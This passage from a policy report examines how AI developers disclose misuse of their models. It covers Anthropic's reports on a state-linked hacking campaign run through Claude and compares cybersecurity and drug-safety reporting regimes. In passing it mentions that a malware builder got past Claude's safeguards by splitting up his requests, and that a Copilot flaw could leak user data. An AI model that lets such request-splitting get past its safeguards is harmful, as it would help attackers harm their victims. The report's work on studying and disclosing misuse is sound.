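As people retold the case, they also put more emphasis on American targets. Anthropic's report described targets "across multiple countries". In written testimony, Graham referred to foreign governments and global companies, while Coates placed multiple targets "across the United States". Magaziner called it an attack "against our country". Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an article for the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, referred to "approximately 30 US targets".

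The reported number of successful attacks changed too. Anthropic had confirmed only a handful of break-ins, but CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported that the group had used Claude to "breach at least 30 different organizations".

Some of the targets may well have been American, but Anthropic didn't say how many, so readers couldn't check these versions against a figure. Anthropic could have given the number of targets and successful break-ins in each region without naming any victim.

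The focus of a debate can depend on the case that prompts it. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canadian ministers argued about when a company should call the police. Both legislatures were responding to real events, but neither could know how common such events were.

### Whether the record exaggerates misuse

Critics suspect that developers exaggerate the danger in their reports to attract attention. An information security consultant quoted in The Stack described the November 2025 report as "90% Flex 10% Value". The research firm Forrester is more sympathetic, but its *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* also describes such reports as marketing. They show potential customers that the company detected an attack and stopped it.

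Anthropic had other commercial interests at the hearing. Graham's testimony promoted the company's tools for defenders, and limits on chip sales would hold back its Chinese competitors. These interests give Anthropic a reason to prefer a case about Chinese spies to one about an American customer. They don't make the testimony false, and Anthropic had supported such limits before the attack.

The best-known figure from the case, that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, also needs careful interpretation. In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people did the hardest part, building the framework that directed Claude.

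Suppose Claude works for 300 hours on an attack and people work for 40, so Claude accounts for 88% of the hours. If people also spent 400 hours building the framework, Claude's share drops to 41%. But they can reuse the framework, and after ten such attacks Claude's share would rise to 79%. Anthropic's figure is therefore a better guide to how much human work a repeat attack would take than to how much skill the first one took.

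Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but noted that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really sped up. Claude had invented login details that didn't work, and most of the attempted break-ins failed.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen, since a Chinese state group could have used a private model. If she is right, the case is even weaker evidence about attackers who want to stay hidden. Graham's simpler explanation is that the hackers chose an American model because American models were the best.

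CyberScoop opened its story on the September 2026 report with Anthropic's claim that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals, and an Associated Press story carried by the radio station WDBO made a similar point. Both articles also quoted Anthropic's warning that its cases weren't typical. The claim is broader than the evidence, because a collection of Anthropic's most notable cases can show only that some unskilled people now manage such attacks.

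There is also good evidence that the record understates misuse. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, and a single case study can involve many victims. In one operation from the September 2026 report, hackers linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another, they reached thousands of organisations through one supplier. Some attacks also succeed often. The French-speaking hacker who used stolen access keys got inside at least 14 of his 42 targets.

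Both sides can be right because they are arguing about different quantities. The public record probably overstates the share of misuse that is state-linked, novel or highly automated, but it almost certainly understates the total, since even an accurate list of published cases gives only a minimum.

### When incomplete evidence is enough

Legislators don't always need to know the total number of break-ins. Suppose a channel for sharing threat information costs $2 million a year and prevents 10% of break-ins, each of which would cost $1 million. The channel pays for itself if there are at least 20 break-ins a year. If the public record contains 24 real ones for a single year, Congress can fund the channel without knowing how many more there were.

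An equally effective licensing system that costs $200 million would need to face 2,000 break-ins a year to justify its cost. The 24 break-ins on record don't show whether the total is that high, so legislators would need an estimate that includes undisclosed cases, or some other reason to act.

The public record is least useful for dividing a fixed budget between types of misuse. In the invented year with 100 state-linked cases and 900 business cases, a government that divided its budget in proportion to published cases would spend 82% of it on state-linked misuse, which made up only a tenth of all cases. That might still be right if each state-linked case did far more damage, but the government would need evidence of this other than the number of published cases.

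Forrester's analysts warn that security teams who dismiss the reports as hype will miss evidence that only AI companies can provide, and they recommend testing defences against the methods described. These tests are cheap, and they are useful even if the attack is rare.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues open their policy report with the Anthropic case and then make 12 recommendations. Most of these concern finding and sharing evidence of attacks, which makes sense when the evidence is thin. They also want governments to require or encourage operators of critical infrastructure to adopt identifiers for AI agents. That would be more expensive, and its value depends more on how many attackers use agents.

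Tests of AI systems can replace some of the missing case data. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers can't wait for a long claims history, because AI changes too quickly for old losses to predict new ones. They recommend using safety and performance test results to help set prices. Governments could use tests of hacking ability in a similar way, but such tests can't measure how many people will try to misuse a model.

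### Confidentiality as cause or excuse

If two companies are under the same law and only one publishes something, the law probably isn't the reason for the other's silence. Anthropic and OpenAI are fairly easy to compare because both are American companies under the same federal laws.

| Information | Published by | Withheld by |
|---|---|---|
| Technical traces of attacks | Anthropic, September 2026 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
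| Number of accounts involved in a case | Anthropic, for several cases in September 2026 | OpenAI, for most of its February 2026 cases |
| Total number of banned accounts | Anthropic, every six months | OpenAI, after the mass suspensions of November 2026 |
| Exact number of national security demands | Neither | Both |

Only the last row looks like the effect of a legal prohibition. The other rows suggest that the companies had a choice.

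Anthropic's change of practice is the most informative comparison, because it involves one company with the same general policies. Congress did not amend the Stored Communications Act between November 2025 and September 2026. Klein's explanation to CyberScoop at the time did not mention a law or a contract. He said Anthropic was sharing the traces with companies and research labs that had agreements with it, but that this was "not something that we wanted to share with the general public".

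This is strong evidence, though not proof, that Anthropic chose what to disclose. The two reports covered different attacks, and the authorities may have asked Anthropic to hold back details of the first while they investigated. Klein also said he could not share all the evidence pointing to China. Some of it may have been classified or come from a partner who wanted it kept private, or Anthropic may have been protecting its own detection methods.

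Of the types of misuse covered in the September 2026 report, the most precise figures concern rivals that copied Claude's abilities. Anthropic names the companies and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. It also describes what some of Moonshot's customers typed, including a question from a user, probably linked to the Chinese military, about whether a person on surveillance footage was behaving abnormally.

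Confidentiality law may explain part of this difference in detail, because it restricts reports on rival companies less than reports on individual users. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to expose its competitors, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the law from that of the company's interests.

A developer's claim that a contract prevents disclosure may be true, but it is harder to test than a claim about the law. Two developers under the same law may have promised their customers different things, and outsiders usually can't read the agreements that large customers negotiate.

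Developers could make such explanations easier to check by publishing how many cases they left out of a report and why. Suppose a developer recorded 400 serious cases and published 40, withholding 30 because of open investigations, 50 because of contracts and 280 because it thought them too ordinary to write up. If it published these counts, readers would know that one recorded case in ten became public and that confidentiality accounted for 80 of the 360 missing cases.

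## Disclosure rules in cybersecurity and what they achieved

Cybersecurity specialists argued about secrecy long before chatbots existed. Some of the arrangements they settled on remove legal obstacles to sharing information, while others force reluctant companies to disclose it. Researchers and auditors have measured the effects of a few of these arrangements, with mixed results.

### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

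Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the usual compromise between publishing a software flaw immediately and telling only the company that makes the program. The researcher who finds the flaw reports it privately and sets a deadline, the company writes a fix, and then one or both of them publish the details. Immediate publication can let attackers use the flaw before anyone has a fix, but if only the company is told, it may leave the flaw unfixed for years without its customers knowing.

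The public entry carries a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. Flaws in AI products get these identifiers too. Pustozerova and colleagues list several, including CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that could leak its user's data.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If a company releases a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install it. Companies fixed 93% of the 376 flaws that the team reported under its deadline between 2019 and 2021. They took 52 days on average in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. These were mostly large companies that knew Google would publish when the deadline passed, so a lone researcher might get worse results.

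*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) provides better evidence by comparing companies' behaviour before and after flaws became public. It estimates that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

Publication also helps attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, found that releasing a fix for a previously secret flaw set off a spike in attacks, which then declined. Attackers can study a fix to work out what it repairs, and many users are slow to install it. Security researchers generally accept this risk because it shrinks as more people update their software.

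In July 2025, Project Zero began announcing flaws about a week after reporting them. Each announcement names the company whose product is affected and the date the deadline ends, but gives no technical details at that stage. This lets customers ask the company about the problem while revealing very little to attackers.

Two security companies that describe the same flaw cite the same identifier, so nobody counts it twice. Double counting is still a problem for researchers who study AI misuse. But the identifier system needs money and staff. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that NIST now adds context to only some of the recorded flaws. He blamed cuts in federal staffing and funding.

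Since 11 September 2026, European law has also required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting (European Commission, *Cyber Resilience Act*). They must tell national response teams within 24 hours (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). These reports go to the authorities first, so the public may still have to wait to learn about the flaws.

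### Sharing groups and the 2015 Act

Companies often want to warn each other without warning the attacker. American banks set up a sharing group for this purpose in 1999, and other industries have followed. Members commonly mark what they send with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that tell the recipient how far the information may travel:

| Label | Who may see it | What it might cover in the furniture-shop case |
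|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the people in the conversation | The name of a suspect |
| Amber, strict | The recipient's organisation | The deployer's identity |
| Amber | The recipient's organisation and its clients | Bank accounts that received the money |
| Green | The wider community, but not the public | The wording of the messages |
| Clear | Anyone | A warning about fake refund offers |

The labels are a convention, not a law. A member that ignores them may lose the group's trust. The labels don't prevent a court from ordering a member to produce a document marked red, and they don't override a privacy statute that prohibits sharing it.

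The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 deals with some of these legal worries. It authorises private companies to share indicators of compromise and other cyber threat information with each other and with the government, provided they remove personal information first. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the Act protects companies that do so from liability, including under antitrust law. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) adds that companies don't waive legal privilege by sharing, and that the Act limits how regulators may use the information against them.

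The Act's authorisation applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so a company can share an indicator that the Stored Communications Act might otherwise protect. The Congressional Research Service notes that recent inspections have found no personal information shared in violation of the Act, so the harm to privacy appears to be small. However, the Act also exempts what companies share from federal and state disclosure laws, so the sharing helps defenders learn about attacks but does not add to the public evidence.

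Legal protection hasn't guaranteed that companies share much either. The government runs a free service, Automated Indicator Sharing, that passes indicators between computers in real time. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, gives its yearly totals:

| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
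|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The Act was in force throughout these years, so a change in the law can't explain the collapse or the recovery. The total fell mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing, over what The Record calls "unspecified security concerns". It recovered mainly because one cybersecurity platform joined in March 2024, and that platform supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants. Anyone who read the totals as a measure of hacking would have wrongly concluded that attacks almost stopped and then rose tenfold. The auditors also asked 135 participants for their views on the service. Only ten replied, all private organisations, and those they interviewed found the service useful.

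Congress has since made the protections less dependable. The Act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress renewed it in November, let it lapse again at the end of January and renewed it on 3 February 2026. The February renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. The Act will expire again on 11 December 2026, as Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. The House version of the yearly defence bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked any long renewal that doesn't also restrict government contacts with social media companies about what people post.

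The lapses are a rough test of how much the Act matters. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term law, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. His members had already built their systems and agreed to share, and companies could reasonably have expected Congress to restore the protections retroactively. A permanent expiry might have a larger effect.

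The Act only partly fits AI misuse. It protects sharing for a cybersecurity purpose, which clearly covers the network address of a hacker who used Claude. The web address of the fake furniture shop might qualify. A romance scammer's script probably wouldn't, because the scam doesn't attack a computer. Daniel thinks lawyers could stretch the current definitions to cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he would like Congress to update them.

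### Mandatory reports to governments

Governments began to require reports partly because victims were not volunteering them. From July 2022 the FBI had secret access to the systems of Hive, a ransomware group that locked organisations out of their files and demanded payment. Agents could see whom the group had attacked and found that only about 20% of the victims had told law enforcement, according to The Record. Most of the victims were American schools, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023). The reporting rate could be quite different for other crimes.

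The FBI could measure this rate only because it had read the offenders' records. AI developers regularly read such records. If OpenAI gave the FBI a list of the targets it found in the Cambodian network's chats, the FBI could check how many had filed a complaint. The FBI might need a warrant for the list, but the resulting percentage would identify nobody. It would also show how far complaint figures understate this kind of fraud.

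*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes a broader American shift from voluntary standards to mandatory cyber reports. The main example is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022. The EU's equivalent is the NIS2 Directive.

| | CIRCIA | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | About 316,000 organisations, by one estimate based on the draft rule | Mostly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing |
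| Deadlines | 72 hours after reasonably believing that a serious incident has occurred; 24 hours after paying a ransom | An early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and usually a final report a month later |
| Who may read the reports | CISA and other federal agencies | The national authority or response team, and other member states if the incident affects them |
| What the public receives | Anonymised findings every quarter | A warning, if the authority thinks the public needs one |
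| Status in late 2026 | Awaiting a final rule | In force, though some countries were slow to adopt it; the EU is negotiating changes |

CIRCIA's effects can't be measured yet because its final rule is still pending. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025, and the rule went to the White House for review only on 1 October 2026. It was still under review on 10 November, when Mascellino (2026) wrote in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

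CIRCIA's safe harbour makes it less risky for a company to report an incident honestly, but it doesn't excuse poor security. As Poireault (2026) explains in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, the company's report can't be obtained through freedom-of-information requests, and regulators can't use it as evidence against the company. The protection covers only the report, so a regulator that learns of the break-in from another source can still act. CISA can also subpoena a company that doesn't report.

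European experience suggests that collecting reports doesn't ensure that the right people see them. The EU's auditors criticised an "insufficient exchange of information" about large cyber incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident*). National security laws restrict what member states may tell each other, and the EU's new alert system still lacked a common way to classify incidents. In October 2026, the EU's governments agreed a position on simplifying the reporting rules (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*), and they now have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

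Even a complete set of these reports would contain little about AI misuse, because the duty to report falls on the organisation whose systems were affected. A hospital seldom knows whether a chatbot wrote the malware that locked its files. The chatbot's developer may know, but its systems worked normally, so it has no incident to report. On CISA's new form, a victim states whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider, and could answer correctly without learning that an AI model was used.

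### Notices to victims and investors

Breach-notification laws require a company to tell people when someone may have stolen their data. California's law took effect in 2003, and every other US state has since passed one. The laws are meant to stop companies from choosing to stay silent, since a company that has lost its customers' card numbers would usually rather not tell them.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* that state disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. They used identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. Because states adopted the laws in different years, they could compare changes in states that had just adopted one with changes in states that had not. People notified of a breach can freeze their credit or cancel a card, and companies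 may spend more on security to avoid having to send notices.

This is unusually good evidence for a disclosure rule, but the effect is small and uncertain. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. Complaints are also an imperfect measure, since a notice might prompt more victims to complain, which would make the laws look less effective than they were.

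The notices work when recipients can act on them in time. If the developer in the furniture-shop case finds a list of the ring's targets, warning those who haven't paid yet could save them money. The nurse has already lost her money, but she could take a notice to her bank. Breach laws don't require the developer to send either message, because nobody stole the targets' data from it.

Listed companies in the United States have a separate duty to investors. Under a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, they must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. They must describe what happened and the likely effect on their business, but can omit technical details if disclosing them would hinder their response.

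The rule also limits how long national-security concerns can delay a disclosure. The attorney general can delay a disclosure by 30 days if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and can then extend the delay by another 30. A final extension of 60 days requires extraordinary circumstances, and anything longer needs an order from the SEC.

AT&T was the first well-known case. It learned in April 2024 that hackers had taken call and text records covering nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved two delays, and AT&T disclosed the theft on 12 July, twelve weeks after discovering it. The delay had an end date, which an ordinary non-disclosure order may not have.

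Offenders can also exploit a duty to disclose. In November 2023 a ransomware group complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the attack. The group had misread the rule, which wasn't yet in effect, but other extortionists could threaten an AI developer with the same kind of complaint.

### Pooled case data

Victims who won't publish their own cases may still let someone else include those cases in combined statistics. Since 2008 the telecommunications company Verizon has published a yearly report on data breaches that combines its own investigations with cases from police forces, insurers and security companies. The 2025 edition covered 22,052 incidents. Contributors can keep their detailed files and supply only anonymised records in a common format.

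Most of the records follow VERIS, a coding scheme that Verizon designed. The scheme classifies an incident by who caused it, what they did, what they affected, and what harm resulted. For the furniture-shop fraud, an analyst might record the actor as organised crime seeking money, the action as impersonation, the target as a customer, and the harm as a fraudulent transaction. The coded record contains no names or messages, so many organisations can contribute cases that their lawyers would not let them publish.

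The scheme shows that competitors and police forces can pool confidential cases for many years, which is relevant when developers say their cases are too sensitive to share. It is harder to show that the reports have reduced crime. Security teams can learn from them which attacks are common among the contributors, but nobody knows what those teams would have done without the reports.

A common format doesn't make a sample representative. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 cases in a pool involve ransomware. If an insurer joins and adds 2,000 ransomware cases, ransomware's share rises from 30% to 42%, even though the number of attacks hasn't changed. Verizon acknowledges that its sample isn't random. For the 2026 edition, for example, Anthropic contributed cases it had chosen from its own bans.

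Coded records also have many blanks. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, analysed 8,257 incidents from 2025. According to Muncaster, it could identify how the attackers got in for only a small share (5%) of intrusions, and it attributed 60% of that share to software flaws. If the attackers' method was easier to identify when they used a known flaw, 60% is too high for intrusions as a whole. The attribution filter would cause the same problem in a coding scheme for AI misuse, where "unknown whether AI was involved" might be the most common entry.

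### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government created in 2022, also checked companies' accounts of major incidents for about three years. Its members, who were officials and private experts, investigated what had gone wrong and published the lessons.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's most important report, from April 2024, concerned hackers linked to China who had used a stolen Microsoft key to read American officials' emails. Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers probably got the key. The Board revealed that Microsoft had told it in November 2023 that this explanation was inaccurate, but had not corrected the public version until March 2024. Outside readers could hardly have discovered this for themselves.

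The Board couldn't compel companies to give evidence, and some of its members worked for competitors of the companies it examined. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members, along with those of its other advisory committees. The Board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telephone companies, and never published a report on it.

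Dixon and Frase recommended a similar board for AI incidents in March 2024. The Microsoft case is a good argument for one, since developers' threat reports rest mostly on the developers' word. The dismissals suggest that Congress should create a board with power to demand records, and do so by statute so that a new administration couldn't end it simply by dismissing its members.

### What carries over to AI misuse

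Coordinated disclosure depends on patching, because publishing a description of a flaw does little harm once users have installed the fix. There is no equivalent fix for people, so a message that fooled the nurse will probably fool others next year. A misuse case also concerns a person, who may be innocent, like the scientist OLAF accused. Developers therefore shouldn't copy the final step of coordinated disclosure, which is to publish the full details.

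Some misuse cases involve something like a software flaw, such as the Iranian malware builder's trick of splitting up his requests. If Anthropic closed that gap, it could describe the trick more safely, but the same trick might work on other companies' models, and nobody can force an update on a model people have already downloaded. A developer could warn its competitors privately before publishing, and still leave the prompts that worked out of the published account.

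The deadline would work better for AI misuse if it applied to a short notice instead of a full account. Developers could be required to publish an entry within 90 days of closing a serious case, unless a court or the attorney general granted a delay with an end date. The furniture-shop entry might read "Case 2026-0417: refund fraud through a business customer's assistant; one account; about 3,000 messages; at least one confirmed victim". Fraudsters would learn little from this entry, and it names neither the ring nor the deployer. In a case as unusual as the one involving a national phone-tapping system, even an entry this short could identify one person, so the developer would have to include the case in a yearly total instead.

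A shared case number would also be valuable. If the police put the same number on the nurse's complaint, a researcher who later saw both records would count one crime instead of two. But if the police file became public, the number would connect the suspect to everything the developer had written. The police and the developer could keep the link between their records confidential until prosecutors file charges.

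Sharing groups may transfer less well to AI, because the developer may not be the victim of the misuse. Pustozerova and colleagues note that security reporting usually assumes that the operator of the attacked system is the victim. A bank that warns other banks can expect useful warnings in return. The developer in the furniture-shop case lost nothing to the ring and may have earned fees from its messages. Voluntary sharing will therefore probably work best for distillation, where the developer is the victim. Daniel also used distillation as his example of an AI threat that the 2015 Act should define.

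For scams, requiring reports is more promising than inviting them. CIRCIA combines confidential reports with public quarterly findings, an approach that would suit scams because it protects the user and the deployer while still producing totals. The draft rule would also make organisations keep their records of a reported incident for two years, so the evidence wouldn't disappear before the police asked for it. But the duty to keep records begins only after somebody has noticed the incident, so it wouldn't help with misuse hidden by zero data retention.

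## How drug-safety reporting works with confidential and incomplete data

Drug regulators publish far more of what they collect than CISA would under CIRCIA. Patients, doctors and companies send them millions of reports a year about suspected side effects. The reports contain private medical details, many are incomplete, and nobody knows how many cases go unreported. Specialists in pharmacovigilance, the collection and analysis of reports of harm from medicines after they go on sale, have found ways to learn from them anyway.

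### From the patient to a public database

Suppose a man takes a new blood-pressure drug and ends up in hospital with liver damage. He or his doctor can report this to the drug's maker or directly to the regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Specialists call this spontaneous reporting because people send the reports on their own initiative and not as part of a study.

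Drug companies have to report adverse events even without proof that the drug caused them. The eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, the federal rule for companies, covers any adverse event associated with a drug's use, "whether or not considered drug related". That includes events from intentional overdoses and drug abuse, so a company can't leave out a case just because the patient misused the product.

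The company has 15 calendar days to report an event that is serious and unexpected (not listed on the drug's label). It reports everything else quarterly for three years after the drug's approval, and yearly after that. A distributor named on the label can pass serious reports to the drug's maker within five days instead of filing them itself. A similar arrangement might suit AI deployers and developers. Companies must keep records for ten years, and the FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if a company fails to keep records or file reports. In the EU and the UK, companies have 15 days to report serious cases and 90 days to report the rest.

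Under the American rule, filing a report is also not an admission that the drug caused the harm. AI developers have no general equivalent, and their explanations after a tragedy can be used in a lawsuit.

The FDA keeps these reports in its Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which replaced an older drug database, FAERS, in March 2026. The FDA says its seven earlier databases received about 6 million reports a year, and that AEMS publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. Britain's Yellow Card scheme has collected more than 1.3 million reports since 1963, and members of the public now submit the most, according to the MHRA, the regulator that runs it. The MHRA's *Privacy Policy* says the law requires it to send all reports of side effects from medicines to drug companies and to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden. The UMC runs VigiBase, the World Health Organization's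 global database.

| System | Who sends reports | What anyone can look up | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEMS (US) | Companies, which must; patients and health professionals, who may | Reports on a given product | Names of patients, health professionals and hospitals; places that could identify them |
| Yellow Card (UK) | The same groups | Suspected reactions to each substance, by sex and ten-year age band, after about a month | Personal details of patients and reporters |
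| VigiBase (global) | National centres in more than 160 countries | Counts by substance, continent and age group | Countries, exact ages, written accounts, medical histories and test results |

One case can enter several databases, or the same database twice. Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, found 26.3 million reports in FAERS at the end of 2025, but only 20.3 million after removing duplicates. About 11.1 million of those were also in VigiBase. Researchers can't use this overlap to estimate how many cases go unreported, because VigiBase takes in American reports, so the two databases are not independent. Panajotovikj and Mestres matched reports on details such as the drug, the reaction, the date, and the patient's age and sex, without using names. Researchers could match AI misuse cases in much the same way if developers all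 recorded the same few details.

### What confidentiality covers

An American company replaces each patient's name with a code before it files a report. The FDA gives even stronger protection to doctors and patients who report voluntarily. The eCFR's *Personnel, medical, and similar files* bars the FDA and the company from identifying them, even in response to an order. The FDA and the company may do so only if the reporter and the patient both consent in writing, or if a court orders disclosure in a malpractice case between them. Patients can see reports about themselves, with other people's names removed. The rule overrides any state law that would allow more disclosure.

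The FDA explained its reasons for protecting reporters' identities in *Protecting the Identities of Reporters of Adverse Events and Patients* (1995). It depended on voluntary reports, which had helped get the antibiotic temafloxacin taken off the market, and it feared that doctors would stop sending them if their names became public. Several commenters wanted the same protection for people legally required to report. The FDA refused because the rule was meant to encourage voluntary reports, and it assumed that mandatory reporters would obey the law anyway. It also refused to restrict access to the reports themselves once it had deleted the identifying details.

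In drug-safety reporting, the FDA won't delete a business or product name on privacy grounds, though a company can still claim that something is a trade secret. By contrast, GAO disclosed what went wrong in its chatbot tests but not which company's product was responsible. A drug-style rule for AI misuse would name the model but conceal the identities of the user, the victim and the employee who reported the problem.

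Withholding written accounts can deprive readers of evidence that a patient was already ill before taking the drug. The UMC doesn't release these accounts even to the qualified professionals who pay for its data, according to its *VigiBase Custom Searches*. The MHRA lets researchers apply for more data than the public listings contain, and an independent committee reviews each application.

A 2016 law also requires the FDA to publish its criteria for posting possible safety problems, according to FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals*. AI developers could similarly publish their criteria for choosing what to include in their threat reports.

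### Finding a signal without a denominator

A regulator may have 20 reports of liver damage from a drug without knowing whether ten thousand or ten million people took it. It can't calculate a rate, but it can check whether liver damage makes up an unusually large share of the reports on that drug. Suppose its database contains these reports:

| | Liver damage | All other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
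| New drug | a = 20 | b = 80 | 100 |
| All other drugs | c = 100 | d = 1,900 | 2,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share for the new drug by the share for all the others:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] ÷ [c/(c+d)] = (20/100) ÷ (100/2,000) = 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4

Liver damage therefore makes up four times as large a share of the new drug's reports. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, proposed treating a result as a signal if there are at least three cases, the PRR is at least 2, and chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what would be expected if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. Here it is about 40, so the new drug easily passes all three tests. Panajotovikj and Mestres instead require at least five reports and a 95% confidence interval for the PRR entirely above 1. The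 interval here runs from about 2.6 to 6.2, so the drug passes that test too.

A signal is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove that the drug caused the reported reaction. Evans and colleagues tried their method on 15 new drugs in Britain and got 481 signals. Of these, 70% were already known side effects, 13% were probably due to the disease being treated, and 17% needed further evaluation.

The new drug might be much safer for the liver than the others, even with a PRR of 4. Suppose a million people took the new drug and another million took the others. There would then be 20 reports of liver damage per million users of the new drug, and 100 per million users of the others. The new drug's PRR is high because people reported so few other problems with it, and does not mean that the drug is four times as dangerous. The FDA warns that nobody can use its reports to work out how often a side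 effect occurs. But according to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, several published studies have wrongly used such ratios to infer causes or calculate how common a reaction is.

The PRR's main advantage is that some kinds of under-reporting cancel out. If doctors report only one in twenty reactions, regardless of the drug or the type of reaction, all four numbers shrink by the same factor and the ratio stays at 4. It also stays at 4 if doctors report every kind of reaction to the new drug twice as often because the drug is new.

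If publicity about liver damage triples those reports for every drug, the PRR drops to about 3.1. A related measure, the reporting odds ratio, is (a/b) ÷ (c/d), or 4.75 in this example, and doesn't change when a and c both triple. But neither measure corrects for publicity about liver damage from this particular drug. If a news story triples a alone, from 20 to 60, the PRR rises to about 8.6 with no additional cases of liver damage.

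A regulator could calculate the same ratio for AI misuse without knowing how many people use each model. If 20% of the misuse reports on a new voice generator involved callers impersonating a relative, compared with 5% for other models, that would be a reason to examine its safeguards. But developers would have to report every case that met a fixed definition. If they submitted only their most notable cases, like those in Anthropic's September 2026 report, the ratio would mostly reflect what each company considers notable.

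### Missing reports and publicity

In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared spontaneous reports with a fuller count of side effects, for example from hospital monitoring. The median study found that 94% of side effects went unreported, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. Across that range, 20 reports could mean anything from about 110 cases to 1,000, so multiplying every count by about 17, as the median implies, would not give a reliable total.

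Even very serious reactions go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a rare condition, often caused by a drug, in which the skin dies and peels away. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study that found 674 episodes over six years. Only 4% of them had reached the national reporting programme.

Publicity can increase the number of reports. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* examined reports about the antidepressant venlafaxine in New Zealand after patients switched to a generic version. The national centre received an average of 6 reports a month before any media coverage, about 25 after newspaper stories, and 79 during four months of television coverage. In France, reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, more than doubled after warnings in 2001, according to *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power,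 Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*.

Some of the New Zealand patients may really have felt worse, because expecting a side effect can produce one (the "nocebo" effect in the study's title). Similarly, publicity about AI scams could prompt more reports and also cause some new scams by giving other criminals the idea.

Drug-safety data also depend on who submits the reports. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that consumers sent 53.4% of the reports in FAERS but only 7.4% of those in Japan's database, where physicians sent 70.5%. A researcher comparing the two databases could easily mistake the effect of this difference for a difference in the drugs' safety.

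### Periodic reports and Sentinel

Regulators deal with the missing denominator in two main ways. One is to make the company estimate it. Companies that sell medicines in Europe must file periodic safety reports that compare the known cases with an estimate of how many people have taken the drug. By default, these reports are due every six months for the first two years on the market, yearly for the next two, and every three years after that.

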